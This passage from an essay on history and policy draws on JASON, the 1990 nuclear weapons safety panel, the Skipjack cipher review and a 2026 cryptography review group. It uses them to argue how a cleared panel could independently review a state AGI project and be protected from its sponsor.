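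The military wanted sharper pictures of satellites and a way to aim laser weapons through the atmosphere. Astronomers could use the idea too, and some people at the 1982 JASON meeting regretted that they couldn't tell astronomers about it. Air Force scientists tested Feinleib's version in 1983, and a team from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested Happer's in December 1984.

In 1985 two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, published the idea of artificial guide stars, which they had thought of independently. Two years later, researchers at the University of Illinois unknowingly began to repeat the military's experiments. By then the Pentagon was keeping secret an idea that had already been published, although its experimental results were still well ahead of those in open research.

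Freeman Dyson, a physicist and JASON member, blamed military secrecy for holding up the whole field of adaptive optics. In *Adaptive optics and the problems of classification*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1998, he recalled studying the subject for JASON in the late 1970s, when it was still unclassified. He worked out the theory, published it in an optics journal and advised the Pentagon that the technique would work well for viewing satellites. The military then classified the subject. Dyson said that astronomers gave up because they saw no point in competing with a programme that was spending billions, while the military's own researchers had little interest in the science.

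That account is too sweeping, because secrecy wasted effort but did not stop the field. Besides the French and Illinois work, the European Southern Observatory and its partners began developing adaptive optics with natural stars in 1986, and had extremely sharp infrared images by October 1989. On the military side, an Air Force team was correcting images continuously with a laser guide star by 1989.

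Accounts of the release differ over who deserves credit. In Web of Stories' *Claire Max and adaptive optics*, Dyson says that Max, a JASON member who worked at Livermore, persuaded the Air Force through long and careful diplomacy that it needed outsiders to examine the work. He also wrongly credits her with inventing the laser guide star, so his memory may be unreliable on the rest. Duffner, an Air Force historian, names William Thompson, a technical adviser at the Air Force's Phillips Laboratory, as the leader of the declassification effort in *Revolutionary Imaging*. Physics Today reported within a year of the release that Thompson drafted new classification rules that satisfied the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department. Max may have won the argument for openness and Thompson may have completed the paperwork, but no document from the time confirms this.

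The process took about a year. It helped that the Cold War was ending and that the Pentagon had cancelled the ground-based laser weapon whose budget had paid for much of the research. Scientists inside the programme also knew, from the open literature and from a National Science Foundation official, that astronomers were about to spend public money repeating the classified work.

On 27 May 1991 Robert Fugate of the Air Force told nearly 400 people at an astronomy conference in Seattle that laser guide stars worked. He showed them a sharp image of a double star that was invisible without correction for atmospheric blur. The astronomers were astonished to learn that the Air Force had sponsored the research since 1982. They still needed better lasers, and the first demonstrations on astronomical telescopes came in 1995 and 1996.

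Nine years would be far too long to wait for a safety method from a state AGI project. Cleared advisers who also work in open science are well placed to notice when outsiders are about to rediscover a secret method, but they can't warn those outsiders without giving the secret away. A panel could negotiate a right to a classification review whenever an outsider publishes the same idea. Under that rule, the laser guide star would have come up for review in 1985, though the Air Force might well have refused to release it because the laser weapon programme was still running.

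## Certifying a secret for the public: nuclear weapon safety and secret ciphers

Once the Air Force had released the laser guide star, any astronomer could test it. More often the evidence stays secret, and the public has only the word of the scientists who saw it. Scientists reported on such evidence in 1990, about the safety of American nuclear weapons, and in 1993, about a secret cipher that the government wanted people to use. Enough has since become public to judge how well they did.

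### Three physicists working for Congress

In February 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories raised concerns about nuclear weapon safety at a House hearing, according to Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*. In response, the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to investigate. Drell, who chaired the panel, led JASON's study of nuclear testing five years later. Foster had directed the Livermore laboratory, and Townes, of the University of California, Berkeley, had advised the Reagan administration on strategic weapons.

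The panel worked for Congress, not for the Energy and Defense departments, which built and deployed the weapons. Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, let the three physicists organise the review and decide what they needed. The departments still controlled the secrets, but they did not set the panel's question, and the committee printed the public version itself. The committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) is unusually blunt about both departments. The panel found that officials had neglected serious problems for years after learning of them. The Energy Department's top nuclear weapons job had been vacant or temporarily filled for more than three years.

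A panel working for that office would have had to make this complaint to its own client. Two reviews, in 1985 and 1988, had already warned the departments about safety. The 1985 group was distressed to find that engineers had identified ways in 1973 to make the stockpile safer, but work on the weapons had not begun until 1984.

### What the panel published

The panel set out to determine whether the process for checking safety was good enough, whether the standards were right, and whether the weapons met them. It answered the first two questions in public, with a lot of technical detail.

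One hazard was that stray electricity might set off a weapon in a crash or fire. A modern weapon has two switches, called strong links, that keep electricity away from the detonators. One closes only when an operator enters a code, and the other only when the weapon senses the motion of a real flight. Tests suggested that an accident would defeat either switch less than once in 1,000 times. If the switches fail independently, an accident would defeat both less than once in a million times, which was the official standard. The laboratories had developed this system in 1972, but only 52% of the stockpile had it.

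Another hazard was the conventional explosive around the plutonium. The ordinary kind can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while "insensitive" high explosive needs an impact at about 1,200. Only a quarter of the stockpile used the insensitive kind. An accidental detonation would probably not cause a nuclear explosion, but it could scatter plutonium over roughly 100 square kilometres, and the cleanup could cost half a billion dollars or more. If the weapon burned without detonating, it would contaminate about one square kilometre.

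The most alarming finding was that some warheads had a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosion than their designers had believed. The designers had simulated accidents in two dimensions. Better computers made three-dimensional calculations possible, and these showed that some of the earlier results were misleading.

The panel also described a danger in the Navy's newest missile, the Trident II. It carried up to eight warheads in a ring around its third-stage motor, and both the motor's propellant and the explosive in the warheads could detonate. If an accident detonated the propellant while a crew was loading the missile onto a submarine, fragments might set off the explosive in the warheads. That could scatter plutonium or possibly even start a nuclear explosion.

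The Navy had accepted this design in 1983 because it wanted the longest possible range with a full load. The panel explained that using insensitive explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, losing about 10% of the range, or using slightly less powerful warheads. A safer third-stage propellant would have reduced the range by less than 4%. Readers without clearance could use these figures to argue about whether the Navy had chosen well, and the figures gave little help to anyone trying to build a warhead.

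The panel also acknowledged that nobody could confirm a one-in-a-million risk for every possible accident, because nobody could anticipate them all. It wanted the departments to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than settle for a "lack of evidence that it is unsafe". A panel reviewing an AI system should ask the same of the system's developers.

### What the panel withheld

The panel put its answer to the third question, whether the weapons met the standards, in a classified section. So the public learned that some warheads were more dangerous than their designers had thought, but not which ones.

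Other scientists soon narrowed this down. Von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* pointed out a hint in the public text that some warheads failed the "one-point" standard, which requires that if the explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion must be less than one in a million. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who was advising other members of Congress, had indicated in a separate report that the problem lay with nuclear artillery shells.

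In July 1991 Kidder graded nearly every American warhead for Congress, from A to D, on its safety features. The new Trident II warhead got a C, and the warhead on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers, got a D. The grades were much clearer than the panel's account, which suggests that the panel could have published a simple table of its own.

The panel wanted every weapon carried on aircraft to have a "fire-resistant pit", with a shell that would hold molten plutonium during a fuel fire. Kidder thought it would be simpler to keep nuclear weapons off aircraft in peacetime, since 84% of serious accidents had involved aircraft. He also pointed out that the older Trident I missile had the same dangerous layout as the Trident II, and that the Navy had far more of them. The panel had mentioned the older missile only in passing, and readers of the public report could not tell whether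 the classified section said more.

The panel also did not estimate how many nuclear test explosions its proposals would require, and von Hippel wrote that readers had to infer this. When President Clinton later sought a complete test ban, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* stated that Drell's panel had concluded that tests were needed to maintain the stockpile. That went beyond the public text. Some of the panel's proposals would have needed tests, but it had not studied whether the country could maintain its existing weapons without them. The report would have been harder to misuse if it had said so.

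### What changed

The panel's advice had its clearest result at the Navy's submarine bases, where crews stopped loading Trident missiles with the warheads attached and instead fitted the warheads once the missile was in its launch tube. This removed the danger of a loading accident setting off the warheads, without requiring a redesign of the missile.

The panel deserves less credit for the SRAM-A missile, because publicity prompted action before the panel reported. Officials had heard private warnings about the missile since 1974, but it stayed on bombers parked near runways, ready for take-off. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* ran a series of articles on weapon safety, and in June the defense secretary took the missile off those bombers. The panel reported six months later.

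Many of the other dangers shrank because the Cold War ended. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), a review for a group critical of the weapons laboratories, describes how the government retired older weapons and took its bombers off alert in 1991. Officials rejected the panel's most expensive ideas. The Pentagon decided that insensitive explosive for the Trident II warhead was not worth its cost of more than $3 billion. The Air Force thought that rebuilding its bombs with fire-resistant pits would create more risk than it removed. Drell himself later argued against changing the nuclear parts of existing warheads if the country could no longer test them.

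Mello suspected that the laboratories were using safety to win work, and the panel's recommendations would have brought them plenty of it. One of the panel's three members had run a laboratory. But Kidder, who was much more sympathetic to a test ban, largely agreed with the panel about the hazards and disagreed mainly about the remedies. A panel on AI could likewise be right about a danger and still recommend an expensive, unnecessary remedy.

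### The review of Skipjack

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a plan to encrypt telephone calls and other private communications in a way that the police could still unlock. A device called the Clipper chip would scramble each call with a strong cipher. Two "escrow agents" would each hold half of the chip's permanent key and release it for a lawful wiretap. At the start of every call, the chip would send a short block of data, the law enforcement access field, containing an encrypted copy of that call's key.

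The NSA designed the cipher, called Skipjack, and kept it secret, so the public could not check whether the agency had left itself a hidden way in. President Clinton therefore promised to let respected outside experts study the cipher and publish their findings. The head of NIST invited the reviewers, and five accepted: Ernest Brickell of Sandia, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif.

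*SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes the reviewers' generous access to Skipjack. They met for three days in June. Skipjack's designer explained the whole cipher and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the team's attempts to break it. The reviewers then worked separately for about a month, met again for three days in July, and published an interim report on 28 July.

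The report has two main parts because an attacker can break a cipher either by trying every possible key or by finding a shortcut.

Skipjack used 80-bit keys, while the older Data Encryption Standard (DES) used 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every key would take about 17 million (2²⁴) times as long for Skipjack as for DES. The reviewers assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. Each halving cancels one extra bit, so it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, before breaking Skipjack cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993. They concluded that for the next 30 to 40 years there was no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack by trying every key.

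The great merit of this calculation is that anyone could check it, but the answer depends heavily on the assumptions about falling costs and the attacker's budget. If costs halved every year, the wait would be only 24 years. An attacker willing to spend about 1,000 times as much (2¹⁰) would need ten fewer halvings and, at the original rate, would get there 15 years sooner. The reviewers gave their own example of a machine that a rich attacker might use. It would have 1.2 billion chips, each costing a dollar and running at a billion cycles a second, and could try every key in a year. They called this speculative, and such chips did not exist in 1993. Even so, the example is somewhat at odds with an unqualified assurance about the next 30 to 40 years.

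Shortcuts were harder to rule out. The NSA had assigned dozens of people to try to break Skipjack, many for at least a year. The five reviewers acknowledged that they could not repeat that work in five weeks. They mostly examined how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and added some tests of their own. Using a Cray supercomputer at the NSA, which agency staff helped program, they confirmed that the cipher's output looked random. They also checked whether Skipjack was vulnerable to "differential cryptanalysis", in which an attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and studies how the results differ. They found no shortcut and concluded that there was no significant risk of one.

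Third, the reviewers concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping the cipher secret. The government still wanted it kept secret, partly to protect the NSA's design methods. It also feared that people who knew the cipher would build devices that used it without giving the police a way in.

### Which claims held

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, published in 1994 by Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a way to cheat the system. A receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the access field passed a test meant to show that it was genuine. The test relied on a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from other data, which has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields on the chip until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The call would then have Skipjack's full protection, but its access field would be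 useless to the police.

Blaze used the government's own hardware to do what officials had hoped to prevent by keeping Skipjack secret, and he did it without breaking the cipher or knowing how it worked. His work did not contradict the five reviewers, who had postponed judging the wider system until a later report because parts of it were still being designed. But a reader who had heard that independent experts had approved Clipper would have felt misled, because the reviewers had certified only the cipher and the flaw was in another part of the system.

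The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, so academic cryptographers could finally attack it. Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds, and researchers often test a cipher by trying to break a version with fewer rounds. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found a way to break a 31-round version slightly faster than by trying every key. They used a new form of differential cryptanalysis that eliminates wrong keys by looking for differences the cipher can never produce.

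Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher, so the reviewers' second and third conclusions have held up. Anyone who suspected the NSA of hiding a trapdoor in Skipjack has been able to look for it since 1998. But one spare round is a much thinner margin than cryptographers generally prefer. The reviewers could not have tested for a technique that outsiders had not yet invented, but they could have published the largest number of rounds that they or the NSA knew how to break. Drell's later panel on nuclear testing judged warheads by how much performance they had to spare, and readers of the Skipjack report needed the same kind of information.

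The 36-year estimate has held up less well. The reviewers calculated correctly that by 2029 breaking Skipjack would cost no more than breaking DES had cost in 1993. They used DES as their benchmark because nobody had shown that they could break it, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. A rich state could already have afforded to break DES in 1993, so the estimate did not mean that Skipjack would be safe from a determined government for 36 years.

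The review did little to win over Clipper's critics. Many objected to the government having access to the keys at all, and no finding about the cipher could answer that objection. Critics also had reason to doubt the reviewers' independence. The government had picked all five. Maher was working on an AT&T telephone that used the chip, Brickell worked at a government-owned laboratory, and Denning had already argued publicly for preserving police wiretaps. The reviewers had also relied heavily on the NSA, which many people distrusted.

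The reviewers' findings were mostly right, but critics in 1993 had no way of knowing that. A panel that included one or two prominent opponents of Clipper, given the same briefings, might have persuaded more people. The reviewers had taken a small step in that direction by asking Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, to suggest tests.

### Cryptographers without clearances

In late November 2026, rumours spread online that AI had broken widely used encryption. On 29 November, a group of researchers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such claims, as Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. The group published the names of its 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Most are university professors, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Chris Peikert of Michigan, and at least five work outside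 the United States. Members do not need clearances to review material that a company can share freely, so the group can include people whom a state AGI project would have to exclude.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's first assignment was to assess a set of mathematical results from Anthropic, whose unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on lattice cryptography. This is a leading type of "post-quantum" encryption, meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic gave the results to several members of the group on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day.

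The group found that the attack did not threaten the two main American standards in practice. The attack was important because the number of steps it needs rises slowly as the lattices grow. In a simplified example that leaves out constants, an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where n measures the size of the lattice's building blocks, and the new one takes n raised to the power log₂ n. When n doubles from 256 to 512, the old attack goes from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹², while the new one goes from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

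In reality the constants are enormous. The group estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, which makes the new attack much slower than the old ones. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so they don't grow in the way that favours the new attack. The group expected others to improve the attack soon. It advised people to keep adopting post-quantum encryption but to choose the strongest versions they could.

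This was certification under very good conditions. The reviewers had a two-week head start, and they used AI to look for versions of the attack that need less computation instead of accepting the first estimate. Their readers could then read the papers themselves. The next day Ryan (2026), writing for the security company Trail of Bits, reached the same conclusion in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. The reviewing group has its own conflicts of interest, since one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both standards. That matters less when anyone can check the work, but it would have been useful to know which members had seen the results early.

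One part of the verdict still depended on Anthropic's own account. The company said it had found no better attack on the standards using ordinary computers, and none at all on another family of lattice systems. The group treated this as meaningful evidence that those systems were secure. But the strength of that evidence depends on how hard Claude searched for attacks, and the group asked AI companies to start reporting which attacks they tried and how much effort they put into each.

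### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December, two days after the group's verdict, the NSA and two other American agencies issued a joint warning about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", which AI companies had reported to them. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). But the NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It also called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Korea Herald.

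The agencies did not describe the discoveries, and the timing suggested they might mean Anthropic's papers. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and valid, but that it concerned different algorithms, already in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published work. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why it was secret, to the NSA.

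Officials had a good reason to say little, because a working attack on a cipher in use is a weapon, and even naming the cipher would show others with powerful AI where to look. But a bank that reads the warning can't tell whether its systems are affected or how long it has to replace them. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts, who could speak only about the public evidence, said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to move quickly.

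Whitehouse's statement certifies the discovery only weakly. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he did not explain how anyone had checked it. He also used the discovery to argue that Britain's existing deadlines for changing encryption were not optional, so he had a reason to stress its importance. He may well be right about both the discovery and the deadlines, but his listeners have even less to go on than Skipjack's critics, who had a report with named authors, a list of tests and a calculation they could dispute.

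A small panel of cleared cryptographers could improve on this without naming the cipher. It could study the attack, publish a range for its cost and the assumptions behind that range, and say whether the recommended replacements resist the attack. Security officials might object that even the cost would help a rival work out which cipher was in danger. The panel could then give only a date by which users should switch, and say whether all its members agreed on it.

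## Protecting the panel from its sponsor: the disputes of 2002 and 2019

The sponsor of a cleared panel can stop funding it, and members who fear this may soften a finding without being asked. Pentagon offices tried to cut JASON off in 2002 and again in 2019. JASON survived both times because people elsewhere in the government wanted its work and acted quickly.

### The break with DARPA

In 2002 JASON's contract was with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology and was one of JASON's main customers. Other agencies paid for JASON's work through the same contract. When DARPA asked to place three people it had chosen on the panel, JASON refused because its members had always selected new members themselves. DARPA then withdrew from the contract, which also cut off the other agencies' funding.

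JASON's members and their supporters negotiated and wrote letters, including one from Rush Holt, a physicist who represented a New Jersey district in Congress. After what POGO calls a public squabble, a more senior Pentagon office, in charge of defence research and engineering, took over the contract, and JASON kept control of its membership.

DARPA's request had some basis, since JASON still had many physicists and a customer may reasonably want a panel to have newer skills. But DARPA could have suggested names and left the decision to JASON. If a panel accepts three members to keep its funding, readers will wonder what other demands it would accept.

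The settlement moved the contract up a level within the same department, so one office could still end JASON's work for everyone. The office that had rescued JASON ended that work 17 years later.

### One contract for every agency

In *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, Steven Aftergood (2019), who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), quotes an unnamed official's explanation of how JASON's funding worked. MITRE and the defense secretary's office had a five-year "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" umbrella contract, which set the terms for future work without ordering any. An agency that wanted a study placed a task order under it, in effect a small contract of its own. A separate task order paid MITRE to run the group.

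Running the group costs money before anyone starts a study. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) lists duties that include organising four meetings a year, managing clearances up to the most restricted levels and maintaining a secure facility for intelligence work. A civilian agency such as the Census Bureau could hardly set all this up for one report.

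JASON's studies are affordable because agencies share its overheads. In 2020 the House of Representatives added $3 million to a defence bill to cover those overheads. Spread over 15 studies, that comes to $200,000 each. If only one agency ordered a study that year and the overheads stayed the same, it would pay the full $3 million on top of the cost of the research.

The office holding the contract could stop every agency's studies by letting the contract expire.

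### The cancellation of March 2019

MITRE's contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019. In November 2018 the defense secretary's office began seeking bids for a five-year replacement with much the same structure, planning to announce the winner in mid-March. On 28 March a Pentagon contracting officer wrote to MITRE to cancel the competition. Hilton (2019) explained in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* that the research and engineering office now needed one study instead of several, so a new umbrella contract did not make "economic sense".

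The one study was to be on electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio. Hilton enclosed an extension of the old contract so that the Pentagon could order the study. He expected the work to happen around Washington instead of at JASON's usual summer base in California. The task order that paid MITRE to run the group would lapse. JASON could still hold its spring meeting, though Hilton acknowledged the decision would affect the meeting's purpose.

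MITRE did not fight the decision in public. It announced that it was "ceasing our support of the JASON program", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*. JASON was a small part of MITRE's business, and ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) reports that MITRE made virtually all its money by running FFRDCs for the government. MITRE therefore had little reason to quarrel with an important customer over $7 million a year.

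The news came out at a House hearing on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper, who chaired the subcommittee that oversees nuclear weapons, asked the head of the NNSA, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract. She had heard that the Pentagon had taken some action and had asked her staff to find out more. The Pentagon had apparently not given a clear warning even to the NNSA, which had JASON studies under way that would stop.

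Heather Babb, a Pentagon spokesperson, first told Defense One that the research office "has not terminated its contract" with MITRE. This was true only because the office had let the contract expire instead. Babb then confirmed that the management order would end on 30 April and that the office would have no contract for JASON afterwards. A person familiar with the programme told Defense One that JASON was set up to do 10 to 15 studies a year and could not operate with only one.

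### What is known about the motive

The Pentagon's official reason was to save money. Babb told Defense News that the department's needs had changed, that it remained committed to independent technical advice, and that it wanted full value from "every taxpayer dollar".

The saving was tiny. Inside Defense put the cost of the old contract at about $35 million over five years, and POGO calculated that the Pentagon spent the equivalent of JASON's annual budget every six minutes. Defense One reported that other agencies funded the studies they ordered, so the Pentagon's saving may have been even smaller. Levinson's *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* attributes all the spending under the contract from 2014 to 2018 to the Pentagon. Both accounts could be right if the other agencies' share of the $35 million passed through the Pentagon.

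The wish to save money also doesn't explain why the research office let the contract expire without finding another office to take it over. A transfer would have saved the research office just as much.

Some observers suspected that officials were tired of hearing bad news. "They were offering the opposite of cheerleading," Aftergood said in WUWF's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, and he thought the department might no longer want to pay for that. In Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019), he speculated that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part. He also saw a wider trend, since the Navy had recently abolished its own research advisory committee after 73 years.

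The motive for ending the contract is a matter of conjecture. Aftergood's source, who knew the contract well, did not know the reason, and the research office refused to discuss it with him. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) both name Mike Griffin, then under secretary for research and engineering, as the official who wanted to end the contract, but they do not establish why. None of these accounts identifies a particular JASON report that had angered Griffin's office. Russell Hemley, JASON's chair, declined to suggest a political motive, though he was looking for a new sponsor at the time and had good reason to be tactful.

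The plan for an electronic warfare study is evidence against retaliation, because an office that wanted to silence JASON probably would not have ordered another report from it. Some people outside the Pentagon also doubted that JASON mattered much. A former intelligence official told Defense News that they had come across only one JASON study in more than ten years, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality". The official thought people were imagining a sinister plan. One study is a small sample, but JASON keeps no record of results that it could use to answer the complaint.

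The known facts fit indifference at least as well as hostility. An office that needed one study had little reason to maintain a service for everyone else. The effect on JASON was the same either way. A rule against punishing advisers for their findings would not have helped, because nobody could show that the Pentagon was punishing anyone, so a panel needs protections that work without proof of a bad motive.

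### The rescue and its terms

On 25 April, five days before the money was due to run out, the NNSA offered to take over, saying that a gap could harm studies that it and other agencies needed. The offer covered eight months from 1 June, and JASON had until 11 May to accept. It was unclear how MITRE would support the group during May.

Physics World described the offer as similar to the Pentagon's contract in all but length. The contract the NNSA signed on 6 June was much narrower, according to ExchangeMonitor. It was worth $5 million and covered three studies, on cybersecurity, the detection of high-altitude nuclear explosions and the ageing of plutonium pits. Only the NNSA could use it, so JASON survived, but other agencies did not regain the access they had lost.

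Some of those agencies got their studies anyway. FAS's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* includes reports with 2019 study numbers for the Census Bureau, the National Science Foundation, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. How these agencies paid is unclear. They may have ordered the studies before the old contract closed, or used the extension that Hilton had enclosed for the electronic warfare study.

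The rescue created a different problem for JASON's independence. The agency now paying to keep JASON open also sponsored the 2019 pit study, and it wanted to make new pits. In June its spokesperson would not say whether it would keep paying after the eight months. About ten weeks before the contract was due to end, JASON finished its letter urging a quick return to pit production.

There is no evidence that the money influenced this advice, and the letter criticized the NNSA's own laboratories. But an opponent of new pits could fairly ask whether JASON would have felt free to tell the agency that had rescued it that the pit factory could wait. JASON could have disclosed the NNSA's support in a sentence at the front of the letter.

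Early in 2020 the NNSA moved to keep JASON for up to another year while the Pentagon worked to restore its old arrangement, as ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Renews JASON Contract* reported. Levinson lists an extension worth up to $10.4 million that January. By the end of the year the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, had replaced the Pentagon as JASON's main funder.

### What Congress did

On 3 May 2019 a bipartisan group of senators and representatives wrote to the acting defense secretary, warning that the Pentagon was depriving itself and other agencies of "sober and sound advice". They asked for a permanent home for JASON in the research office, the Pentagon's acquisition office or the NNSA. In its account of the letter, FAS argued that it would be pointless to force JASON on an office uninterested in its work.

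A House spending subcommittee took another approach in its bill for 2020, which would have required the NNSA to commission at least one more JASON study, on the agency's fusion research, and perhaps a second, Defense Daily reported. Having studies to complete would have made JASON harder to close.

JASON's main protection was section 222 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. The House bill would have required the defence secretary to seek a contract with JASON. The Senate bill had no similar provision, and negotiators agreed on a modified version. According to FAS, the Pentagon had to engage JASON "on an ongoing basis" on science, technology and national security, including ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats". FAS noted at the time that Congress had moved the job from the research office, which had let the contract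 lapse, to the acquisition office. Congress also called for a JASON assessment of electronic warfare programmes, the subject of the only study that the research office had still wanted.

Two weaknesses soon became clear. Negotiators in the U.S. Congress expected that other agencies could use the new contract, but they said so only in their explanatory report, which does not have the force of law. The act also did not guarantee any money, and for fiscal 2021 the Pentagon requested none for JASON, despite the direction to keep using it. The House therefore added the $3 million for overheads, and negotiators kept it in that year's defence authorisation bill. The bill only permitted the spending, because Congress provides the money in separate appropriations acts.

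A department can thus formally comply with a law like section 222 by signing a contract with the panel, but still undermine the panel by requesting no money for the contract and ordering no studies.

### JASON since 2021

The Pentagon restored the umbrella contract. In late November 2020 it confirmed that it would invite bids, and it limited the competition to non-profits and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). SAM Daily's *JASON Recompete* (2021) carries the revised invitation, dated 21 January, with bids due the following day. According to HigherGov's procurement record *HQ003421D0010*, MITRE was the only bidder and won a contract worth up to $47 million that several agencies could use.

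Which office is now in charge of JASON is unclear. The Pentagon's announcement, carried by Defense Daily, named the acquisition office, as Congress had wanted. The HigherGov database instead lists the research and engineering office for both the 2021 contract and an order placed under it in 2026. That listing may be outdated. If it is current, JASON is back with the office that let its contract lapse in 2019.

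By March 2026 agencies had committed about $46 million under JASON's contract, or roughly $9 million a year, up from the $6.6 million a year that Levinson calculated for 2014 to 2020. Inflation accounts for part of the increase. Orders by then totaled $52 million, more than the contract allowed, and the Pentagon raised the limit in March 2026, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026).

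JASON's public output is much harder to follow. FAS's list of unclassified reports has seven dated 2020, two dated 2021, two dated January 2022 and none later. FAS describes the list as a selection and may have stopped updating it. The contract record includes studies of space systems, unusual sensors and pulsed power, so the group was clearly doing other work. The plutonium study whose summary the NNSA published in August 2026 is the clearest recent sign of activity.

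The dispute does not seem to have made JASON timid. In October 2021 it reported on Havana syndrome, the unexplained illnesses among American embassy staff that many people blamed on a foreign weapon. JASON found no compelling evidence that anyone had attacked the staff with radio waves or any other directed energy.

It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon had signed a new contract for JASON by the end of 2026. It had extended the period for placing orders under the existing contract from 31 March to 27 August 2026. In May it began looking for a host for a follow-on contract, and planned to consider only FFRDCs and similar university centers because of "the need for unbiased research". HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* gives the group's size as about 70, more than any earlier count.

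JASON probably still exists, because in March MITRE received a one-year order, worth up to $7 million, to manage it until 28 February 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026). But unless the Pentagon extended the old contract again or signed a new one, agencies have had no umbrella contract for ordering new studies since late August. Outsiders can't tell whether JASON can take on new work.

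### Money, law and the number of sponsors

A panel reviewing a state AGI project would need funding that continues during a dispute with its sponsor. JASON's funding was due to run out at the end of April 2019. Congress passed its direction nearly eight months after that date, and the new umbrella contract began 22 months after it. At $6.6 million a year, JASON would have needed a reserve of about $4.4 million to keep working until Congress acted, or about $12 million to keep working until the new contract began. Congress can appropriate money that stays available for several years, so the panel's host could hold such a reserve without asking the project for it each year.

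An AI panel would also have to pay for computing, and a single search for very rare failures could cost nearly as much as JASON used to spend in a year. If the project lent the panel its own computers for free, its managers could delay an unwelcome review by claiming that the machines were busy. The panel should have its own computing budget, even if security rules require the computing to be done inside the project's buildings.

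The law that sets up the panel should settle the points Congress left open in 2019. It should name an office outside the project to hold the contract, give every relevant agency the right to use it, and provide money for overheads. It should also require that office to notify Congress, say, 90 days before ending the contract or letting it expire. In 2019 MITRE had about a month's notice, and Cooper raised the matter publicly only three weeks before the money ran out. With three months' notice, Congress could have asked questions while the competition for a new contract was still open.

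Having several customers clearly helped JASON. The NNSA stepped in because it had studies to lose. The Navy's committee mainly served the Navy, and nobody saved it, as Lobner (2019) records. Two cases are weak evidence, and JASON was also more famous. But JASON's customers all depended on one contract, so having several did not prevent the crisis. If two offices had each held a contract open to all agencies, the expiry of either one would have been only a nuisance. This would cost more, since both offices would have some overheads.

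A state AGI project would make it hard to find a second sponsor. The project would own the evidence, and few other agencies would have questions about it that they were allowed to ask. The NNSA might want to know whether the system could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and the Department of Homeland Security how well it could attack power grids. CAISI would be an obvious customer for safety findings, but it is small and its independence is in doubt.

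All these agencies answer to the president. The NNSA could rescue JASON in 2019 partly because nobody above it objected. A president who saw the AGI project as vital to national security might well object to a similar rescue, and then a dozen sponsors in the executive branch would offer little more protection than one. At least one sponsor should therefore be a congressional committee, like the one that commissioned the 1990 review of nuclear weapon safety. The committee could pay the panel and publish its report, although the president's officials would still control who could see the project's files.

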